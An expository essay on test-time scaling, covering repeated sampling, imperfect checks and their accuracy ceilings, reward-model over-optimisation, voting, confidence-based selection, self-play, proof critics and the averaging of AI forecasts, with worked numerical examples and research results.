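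*Coverage* is the share of problems on which at least one candidate is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts on five benchmarks: two sets of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs, one of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults reported in public software projects. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 for the software faults. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

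Real coverage grows more slowly than the formula suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the answers published by Brown and colleagues. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would cover 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they cover only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The Pythia family, a series of small research models, solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

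Coverage can also make a model look better than it is. On the word problems, Brown and colleagues compared only the final answer with the answer key, so a lucky guess counted as a success. By this measure, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and luck probably accounts for some of the increase. They also read 105 of the chains of thought that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on easier problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90%. That is reassuring about Llama but weak evidence about the smallest models.

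### The ceiling

A real check can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Let t be the share of right answers it accepts, and f its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula because more attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but don't change the probability that an accepted answer is right. If a model is right 5% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 72%.

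| Attempts | Success with a perfect check | Success when f = 2% | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 70.4% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

For the first ten attempts, the imperfect check is almost as good as the perfect one. After fifty, further attempts add hardly anything. A system that stops at the first accepted answer would make 14 or 15 attempts on average, so most of a larger budget would go unused.

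A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt beats this system without any check. To match that, the weaker model would need a check that accepts no more than 1.3% of wrong answers. To be right 99% of the time, it would need a check that accepts only about 0.05% of them.

Still, the check raised the weaker model's accuracy from 5% to 72%. It would also raise the stronger model's from 80% to 99.5%, if it accepted the same 2% of that model's mistakes. But the check is not enough when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the same check could not raise its accuracy above about 5%, because about nineteen in twenty accepted answers would be wrong. Hard problems, which need the most attempts, therefore also need the best checks.

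Wrongly rejecting good answers is less serious, at least when the check never accepts bad ones, because the system then just needs more attempts. Such rejections are common. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 contest problems had tests that failed at least one solution known to be correct, and that 11.3% of the software faults had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same program. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based check that expects "2 hours" and rejects "120 minutes".

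If a check accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the ceiling further. If the check in the table accepted only half of the right answers, the ceiling would fall from 72% to 57%. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse this with the difference t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. A check that accepts 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has an index of zero. The answers it accepts are no more likely to be right than the ones it rejects, so a system that used it would gain nothing from searching.

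### Tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for the ceiling in programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises with a few tests per exercise, and extended versions of both with many more tests. They used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to find out which accepted programs worked. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every HumanEval exercise and 50 for every MBPP exercise.

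In one exercise, the task was to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were faulty. For many of the weaker models, the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up.

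Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a system should make when mistakes are penalized. They gave a system one point for submitting a working program, took away between zero and eight points for a faulty one, and gave nothing if no program passed. Even with computation treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a faulty program lost four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With larger penalties, the best number could be zero.

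The number of attempts worth making is limited because some problems are easy and others are hard. The ceiling formula alone doesn't explain this limit. If every problem had the same p and f, every accepted answer would be equally likely to be right, and it would be worth either continuing for ever or never starting. Suppose instead that a model solves half of the exercises 50% of the time and the other half once in a thousand attempts, with a check that accepts 2% of wrong programs. After ten attempts, nearly all the easy exercises have an accepted program, and 98% of those programs work. Any new acceptance after that almost certainly belongs to a hard exercise, where nineteen in twenty accepted programs are faulty. A system should therefore give up on a problem after a few failures if leaving it unsolved would do little harm.

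Code Llama and Cohere's Command models were exceptions. Their best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The study also covered only programming exercises with human-written tests. All of these models are weak by current standards, but the ceiling applies to any model whose check has a false positive rate above zero.

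### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' accepted programs are less often faulty. But Iyengar used the same programs and found that the false positive rate, the share of faulty programs that the tests accept, rises with the strength of the model. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

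Both findings can be true because one is the share of accepted programs that are faulty, and the other is the share of faulty programs that are accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and each writes 1,000 programs. The weak model writes 100 good programs and 900 faulty ones. About 14 of the faulty ones pass the tests, so about 12% of its accepted programs are faulty. The strong model writes 900 good programs and 100 faulty ones. About 31 of the faulty ones pass, so about 3% of its accepted programs are faulty. A user can trust the strong model's accepted programs more, even though its faulty programs are far more likely to pass. They probably pass more often because a capable model gets the obvious cases right, and its remaining mistakes concern unusual inputs that a short set of tests leaves out.

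A developer cannot measure how often a check accepts wrong answers once and rely on that figure for later models. A check that accepts 2% of wrong answers would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 99.5%. If it instead accepts 31% of that model's wrong answers, accuracy would rise only to 93%.

A check that gives a score can be adjusted by changing its pass mark, unlike a set of tests that a program either passes or fails. Iyengar compared 19 *reward models*, which are models trained to rate answers, on solutions to mathematics problems by a small and a large version of Llama. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. Iyengar then reset the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed. With that change, only nine of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the large model, about the number expected by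 chance.

Another remedy is to ask several judges, which works well if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong mathematics answers. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, six or more of the eight would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. This happened with a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

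More verdicts therefore helped very little in mathematics. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93% to about 96%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 51% to 53%. The final success rate moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of right ones by 7%, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. In the ceiling formula, the ceiling for a given model depends only on the ratio of f to t, so more judges raise it only if they reduce that ratio.

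Models that write answers also tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B would add five points on MATH if the two failed independently, but the combination added 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults that people have screened for quality, each of 175 submitted systems failed to fix the same 26. Combining models can still be useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a system of several models that solved 72.9% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $38.90 per puzzle, and attributes the result to differences in how the models reason.

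### Choosing the highest score

Many tasks have no test that can accept or reject an answer, only a graded estimate of its quality. This estimate is called a *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality we care about. The system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and that the value and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one). The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is about 3.24 on average. The sum of two such draws has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, on average. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of a high score is value. The winning candidate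 is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, while a perfect scorer would have found one worth about 3.2.

The winner is worth less than its score, but much more than a random candidate, which is worth zero on average. With errors of this kind, more candidates always help. The danger comes from *heavy-tailed* errors, which are occasionally far larger than a bell curve would predict. A simple approximation is a fault in the scorer that gives one candidate in a hundred a random bonus of between 0 and 1,000 points.

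| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With ten candidates, usually none has the bonus, and the faulty scorer works almost normally. With 1,000, about ten have it, and the system picks the one with the largest bonus regardless of the candidate's actual value, which is no better than picking at random.

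Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) credits Kwa and colleagues with the argument that a reward model's errors dominate among its highest scores, especially when the errors are heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues add that heavy tails do not always cause harm, because the effect depends on whether right or wrong answers get the most extreme scores.

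Their analysis starts from the observation that the system succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the outcome depends mainly on which kind of answer scores higher on average. With many, it depends on which kind varies more. A scorer that rates right answers higher on average, but wrong answers less consistently, will therefore improve the system at first and damage it later. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the change comes at roughly

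n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

candidates, where μ stands for the average score, σ for the standard deviation, and c and w for correct and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the change comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.4, it comes at about 23. Beyond that point accuracy gradually falls towards zero, which is worse than making one attempt. A pass-or-fail check cannot do this kind of damage on a single problem, where its success rate only levels off.

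Yano and colleagues tested the idea on the answers that Brown and colleagues had published, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. They scored the answers with several highly ranked reward models. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a wrong answer can get the top score when there are many candidates. As they added candidates, accuracy rose and then fell in some cases and stalled in others. Brown and colleagues had seen it stall on MATH, where going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method, whether reward model or majority vote, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

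A system can sometimes stop generating candidates before extra ones start to reduce accuracy. Yano and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treated the higher-scoring curve as the right answers, and estimated n* without knowing which answers were right. On problems where one reward model prone to over-optimisation did harm, stopping at the estimated n* gave better accuracy with less computation. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more candidates would have kept helping. The method assumes that answers are either right or wrong, so it is unclear how well it would work for an essay or a business plan.

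### The case for search with a check

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) emphasise how much a system loses without a check. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, they compare two ways of preparing a model to use a large token budget. One trains the model to imitate successful solutions. The other lets it produce its own solutions and uses information about which are correct, either in training or in a search.

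The performance measure rewards speed by giving the model a point for each token of its budget that remains once it has reached a correct solution. Let H be the budget and n the number of training examples. In the worst case, the imitating model falls short of the best achievable score by an amount proportional to at least H/√n. A simple method that uses correctness falls short by an amount proportional to at most H/n, ignoring slowly growing factors. If n equals H, the first quantity becomes √H and the second stays constant, so quadrupling the budget roughly doubles the gap between the two methods.

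The result holds when the original model's solutions vary a good deal in quality and the model has a reasonable chance of producing one that is better than its average. Then a model trained by imitation has to copy a mix of long and short solutions, while one that learns from results can move towards the better ones. Setlur and colleagues found that the models they examined met both conditions, and their experiments on mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. A simple search that kept the best of several answers also beat S1, a model trained by imitation, at a range of budgets.

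This result strongly supports using checks but only partly supports search, because the theorem covers methods that use correctness during training as well as methods that use it while answering. A model that has learned from a check in training may need no search on a new problem.

Better checks can also raise the highest accuracy that selection can reach, without any change to the model that writes the answers. On MATH-500, choosing answers by a majority vote of Iyengar's judges gave about 81% accuracy, while choosing by Weaver's score, which combines many weak checks, gave between 86% and 93%. But on GPQA, Weaver's score reached only about 43%, compared with the 46% to 49% that Iyengar obtained with a single verdict per candidate. No selection method was best for both subjects, and Iyengar recommends first testing the options on a small sample of problems with known answers.

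The value of a check also depends on how many candidates there are. Iyengar studied a language model that judged proposed repairs to the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. With one proposal per fault, submitting every proposal fixed 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only those the judge rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and there were no other proposals to submit instead. Iyengar's planning method therefore did not use the judge when there was one proposal, and used a low pass mark for two and a higher one for four or more. In these figures, leaving a fault unsolved counts as no better than submitting a bad repair. If a bad repair does damage, as in the scoring that Stroebl and colleagues used, a strict judge may be worth using even for a single proposal.

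### ARC Prize's two conditions

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues gave two conditions for reliable automation: knowledge of the subject and feedback that a system can verify. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* tightened the second condition to "exact" feedback on whether an answer is correct. Taken literally, both versions give conditions that are sufficient for automation, not necessary. But the foundation also uses them to predict where automation will stop, since it expects automation to spread only to areas where companies can afford to collect the knowledge and build the checks.

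The condition about knowledge seemed well supported while the leading models were failing at the foundation's new games. Astra's later success casts doubt on it, unless the model had practised on enough similar games, which is possible. The condition is also hard to test, because one can explain almost any success afterwards by saying that the training must have covered the subject.

Programming is a better test of the second condition than the games, where a player who finishes a level knows it. The contest and software tests that Brown and colleagues used sometimes reject correct programs, and the HumanEval tests accepted nearly a third of GPT-4o's faulty programs. Repeated attempts still produced large gains on all of them. On GPQA, consulting more judges improved the results even though the judges had no exact feedback. Search can therefore work without an exact check, but the benefit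 shrinks gradually as false positives become more common relative to right answers.

However, the foundation said "reliably", which is a much more demanding standard. A system that is wrong in 28% of the answers it submits is too unreliable to be handed a task. To reach 99% accuracy, a model that is right half the time needs a check that accepts no more than about 1% of wrong answers, and a model that is right 5% of the time needs one about twenty times as strict. The foundation's condition is close to correct for difficult tasks where mistakes are serious. It is too strict for tasks where a person will review the result anyway, or where a moderate improvement is useful.

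Chollet and colleagues describe building checks as expensive, specialised work, and expect people to do it first for the most important problems they can afford. One way to obtain a check is to translate the problem into a form that already has one. Brown and colleagues suggest doing this for mathematics by rewriting ordinary statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The computer's check is then practically exact, but it applies to the translated statement. If the translation changes the meaning of the problem, the system can find a valid proof of the wrong statement, so translation and proof checking together again have a false positive rate above zero.

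## Choosing among answers that nothing can check

Translating a problem into Lean works only if the problem can be stated exactly. Nobody can write "the government will fall before July" in a form that a computer could verify today. A system that has produced a hundred forecasts of the event must pick one or combine them without knowing which are good.

How much the lack of a check matters depends on whether anyone can later find out which answer was right. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, though perhaps only after someone has acted on it, and a system can learn from the forecasts that turned out badly. Experts can determine whether a long proof is valid or a piece of medical advice is sound, if someone pays for their time, so a system can send them only its best candidates. Neither approach works for a question like whether a company should have moved its headquarters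 abroad, because no one will ever learn how it would have done at home.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for checking an answer. Most of their experiments use problems with known answers, which they hide from the system until it has chosen one. This makes the results easy to measure, but the methods may work less well on problems whose answers nobody knows.

### Voting

The simplest substitute for checking is to generate many answers and take the most common one. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency, although the winning answer needs only a plurality.

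Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 45%, and various others in the remaining 15%. The right answer gets the most votes only about 29% of the time with 100 samples, and about 4% of the time with 1,000. Voting is therefore less accurate than taking a single sample, and adding samples makes it worse. If the right answer still appears in 40% of samples but no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the right answer is practically certain to get the most votes with 100 samples. Voting over many samples therefore works when the right answer is the most common one, even if most samples are wrong.

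*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) tested this on programming-contest problems with the right answers hidden. Because two programs are rarely identical, the voting method it used groups programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, then picks one from the largest group. The method did well when the largest group was right. Its success rate dropped sharply when the right programs formed only the second-largest group, and it could not find them when their group ranked third or lower.

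Voting also only works when answers can match. Two numbers can be the same, and two programs can behave the same way, but two business plans will almost never match.

### The model's own confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about which token comes next. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the model is nearly certain and the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If each has 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. Every model already produces these probabilities, so a system can use them to rank any set of answers, even if no two of them match.

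In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) keep the answer whose last part has the lowest median entropy. They compared this method with voting on seven sets of problems, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows four of them: two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), GPQA's science questions and LiveCodeBench's programming problems.

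| | One answer | Most common answer | Most confident answer | Right answer among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
| Average of all seven sets | 38.8% | 46.0% | 44.1% | 66.8% |

Choosing an answer by voting or by confidence beats a single answer on average, and neither method is reliably better than the other. A perfect check would have added 28 points to the average, whereas voting added about seven and confidence about five.

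The same method can choose between designs, where voting is impossible. Giannone and colleagues gave a model a picture of a three-dimensional part, had it write instructions for building the part, and measured how much the result overlapped with the true shape. On shapes unlike those in its training, the average overlap was 0.41 for a single attempt and 0.45 for the most confident of many attempts. Picking the best of 128 attempts each time would have given an average of 0.83.

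The model's confidence can also be used to guide an answer while it is still being written. In a method called particle filtering, the system writes 16 answers in parallel, in short steps. From time to time, it drops the answers in which the model is less confident and continues from copies of the others. On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, this raised the share of correct answers by 6.1 percentage points on average. For 2026 alone, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.7%.

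In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers but withheld them. Medical advice is closer to a task whose answers cannot be checked. HealthBench-Hard consists of difficult health questions, each with a *rubric*, or list of criteria with points, for marking responses. Giannone and colleagues used 100 of the questions, with one medical language model writing the responses and a larger one marking them. Choosing the most confident response lowered the average score by 1.5% compared with taking one at random. They suggest that a confident response may leave out things the rubric asks for. Particle filtering raised the score by 8.7%, so confidence was still useful for steering the writing, even though it was a poor guide for choosing among finished responses.

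### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a question that can't be checked mechanically, such as whether medical advice is good, into smaller ones that are easier to judge, such as whether the response includes the right drug or advice on when to seek help. A system can use these judgments to choose between responses or to guide the writing.

Giannone and colleagues tried the second use. They gave the rubric to a copy of the model and mixed the copy's next-token probabilities with those of the original model early in the response. Later they favoured the drafts on which the two models agreed most. With eight drafts, the average score rose by 4.8%. The gain reached 26.5% on questions that called for complex responses, which is the figure given in the paper's summary.

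The guide had seen the same criteria that the marker later used, so higher scores were to be expected. Surprisingly, the gain was smaller than the one from particle filtering, which didn't use the rubric. The experiment shows that a model can follow a rubric, but not that patients would be better off. A rubric score is a proxy, and a response can meet every criterion and still miss what matters in a particular case. Whoever writes the criteria must also already know a good deal about what a good answer contains.

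### Practice on invented problems

Yoshiyama and colleagues' system generates checkable problems similar to the target problem, practises on them, and then attempts the target problem without checking its answer.

One of their target problems gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, for the largest common divisor that a group of K numbers from the list can have if the group includes that number. The system invented three easier problems:

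- find the largest whole number that divides at least K numbers in the list;
- count how many numbers in the list each divisor divides;
- for each number, find its largest divisor that also divides at least K numbers in the list.

The third is nearly the original problem in other words.

One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a program and then a problem that the program solves. Running the program on some inputs gives the correct outputs for the tests, so the tests match the problem by construction. A second copy, the solver, attempts the problem, and the system trains it towards answers that pass the tests. If the solver succeeds in a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|r − ½|. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, which pushes the proposer towards problems the solver can learn from.

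The test used LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B, another small model, solved sometimes but in less than 70% of 512 attempts. Self-play raised the share of correct programs among eight submissions by 35 percentage points, with no check on the target problem. Most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds of training. Self-play beat voting overall, although voting was slightly better where correct programs already formed the largest group.

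It gave almost no improvement on problems the model had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that the model must already be able to solve a problem occasionally, and that practice makes it do so more consistently.

Self-play gets new information by running the invented programs, whereas voting and confidence use only what the model already produces. This reliance on running programs also makes self-play hard to apply elsewhere. The target problems here could be checked, although the checks were withheld, and the similar problems invented for self-play could be checked too. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest extending the method to simulators and databases, which can also return definite results. A manager whose employees keep leaving could invent similar companies, but could not find out which of their pay policies worked.

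### Critics that look only for errors

Mathematicians can usually tell whether a proof is valid, but reading one may take days, and AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can read them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a critic to reduce the reading. The critic is meant to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting almost no valid ones, and experts read the rest.

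Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, t the share of valid proofs that the critic passes, and f the share of invalid ones that it passes. For each valid proof they find, the experts must read on average

1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

proofs. This is the ceiling formula for imperfect checks turned upside down. There, the invalid answers that passed were mistakes that the system submitted. Here they cost an expert's time, and the expert catches them.

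Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stop helping a critic that simply asks a language model many times whether the whole proof is valid and counts the answers. Their alternative separates finding errors from judging them, on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each half and quarter. A validator then considers one suspected error at a time and judges, in 16 separate runs, whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if enough runs confirm any one error.

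They tested this on three sets of competition and research problems with known solutions, which they hid from the critic. They chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. When at most 5% of valid proofs could be rejected, splitting the work left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs on average than voting did. Training the validator increased the reduction to 57%.

On the research-level problems, voting rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs and the new method rejected 58.0%. If one proof in a hundred is valid, an expert without a critic reads 100 proofs for each valid one. Voting reduces this to about 68, and the new method to about 45. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the pass marks using the same proofs they report results on.

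They also used the method, with stronger models, on mathematics not yet known to be correct. It found errors in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the errors, though the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. Combined with a system that writes proofs, the method also helped to settle three open conjectures in a branch of the Langlands programme, a large project linking number theory to other fields. Experts confirmed those proofs too. No automatic check was available in these cases, but the successes don't show how many valid proofs the critic rejected.

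### Averaging forecasts

Forecasting is a good way to test methods for choosing among answers that cannot be checked. A forecast cannot be checked when it is made, but the outcome later shows how well the method worked.

With numerical forecasts there is no need to pick a winner, since a system can average them. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance s² and any two errors have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has error variance

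rs² + (1 − r)s²/n

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. However many forecasts a system averages, variance of rs² remains. With s² set to 1:

| Forecasts averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The last column uses a measured value, 0.77. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found that this was the average correlation between their errors. Spiro cites values between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters. If all the people and models were equally accurate individually, two people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would together beat any number of such models.

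The comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Two perfect forecasters who both give an event its true chance of 70% would therefore have identical errors, because neither can know whether it will happen. The human figures also come from a different study. However, all three models did share the fault of giving "yes" too high a probability on average, and averaging does not remove an error that every forecaster makes in the same direction.

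*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models in general. Because their errors are correlated, the gain from adding models levels off, and a less accurate model can be the better addition. If the errors were independent, it would be best to combine the most accurate models.

This is because, for any one question, the squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 70%, so the average squared distance is 0.01. Subtracting gives 0.09, which is the squared error of a 70% forecast.

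The subtracted term is never negative, so by this measure averaging several forecasts is never worse than picking one at random, and is better whenever they differ. This holds even though nobody can check any of the forecasts. It refutes the stronger reading of Pfister and Jud's conclusion, that producing many candidates is useless without an advance check. But it gives little support to *massive* trialling, because most of the benefit comes from the first few forecasts.

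In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of mixing forecasts from newer models. They work at Mantic, which builds forecasting systems. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and gave the models only information that would have been available at the time. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro added at most 0.6 points to the better model's score, because their forecasts were so similar. Adding an open model that Mantic had trained on other forecasting questions raised the score by about 2.7 points.

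They then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out made the score 1.7 points worse, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini made it less than 0.1 points worse. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and they warn that the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

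Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had far more data, taken from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of future events and scores them later. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker members of a group could together match its strongest. In 11 groups, at least one pair did as well or better, and in all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest member's score. The groups averaged about 70 possible pairs each, so picking a winning pair in advance may be harder than finding one afterwards. Adding a third or fourth model did not consistently help.

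### What forecasters learn from past outcomes

For this result, Peng and colleagues used earlier questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model, instead of taking a plain average. The gain therefore came partly from combining forecasts and partly from past outcomes. The same is true of Mantic's best team, whose most heavily weighted member had trained on resolved questions. The mix of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 0.6 points, is the cleanest measure of answer-time sampling alone, though Aitchison and colleagues used the outcomes to find the best proportions. Grok 4's contribution shows that an off-the-shelf model can add more if it differs enough from the others.

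Tournament results make these sources of improvement even harder to separate. Metaculus has run contests between AI systems and professional forecasters for several years. In June 2025 it published results titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", and the results it published that October still showed the professionals clearly ahead. Metaculus (2026), a February press release, projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. The professionals were still ahead in the spring 2026 tournament, where Metaculus reports that 173 AI systems answered 297 scored questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus's results as of May seemed to show AI approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but still far from the professionals.

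On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records, on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls the tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", but the ForecastBench result also suggests that AI systems can compete with top human forecasters.

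The winning systems combine several models, search for news and data, and reason at length. Their makers also learn from past events, since they can give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. Hindustan Times points out that no human forecaster can forget an outcome and try again. The best practices in Metaculus's 2025 survey of forecasting-system makers included averaging several forecasts and reviewing the system's reasoning on past questions. Tournament rankings don't show how much each practice contributed to a system's performance.

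Most of the progress since 2025 probably came from better models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, sampling, searching and tuning on past questions together add about as much as six months of general progress.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear, because controlled comparisons of the same model reasoning briefly and at length about future events are hard to find. Telling the Future argues that the main advantage of AI is the amount of research it can do, and that in half an hour a model can do work that would take the writer a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This benefit of extra computation comes from gathering evidence rather than generating more candidate answers. Not every detail of how a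 system gathers evidence seems to matter, however. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven systems that used the same model with different search tools, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce.

### Late feedback and none

All of these improvements depend on questions whose answers eventually become known. The outcome comes too late to help with the current forecast, but it shows which models to trust next time, how similar their errors are and whether they lean towards "yes".

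Outcomes settle only part of a conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if one party won the next election, compared with if it lost. Only one of those results will happen, so nobody will see what would have followed the other. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts the blog spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

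Causal questions are even harder. Voters may be more likely to choose a certain party when the economy is already weakening. Crashes would then be more common after that party wins, even if it did nothing to cause them, and a forecaster could predict the crashes correctly while being wrong about the effect of the vote.

Most decisions depend on questions of this kind. A manager deciding whether to raise salaries wants to know how many people would stay because of the raise. Next year's resignations will show how many stayed, but not how many would have stayed anyway. A system can still average twenty estimates of the effect, and the average is still guaranteed to be at least as good as a random pick. But without knowing the true effect, nobody can measure r or tell whether the twenty estimates contain twenty pieces of evidence or little more than one.

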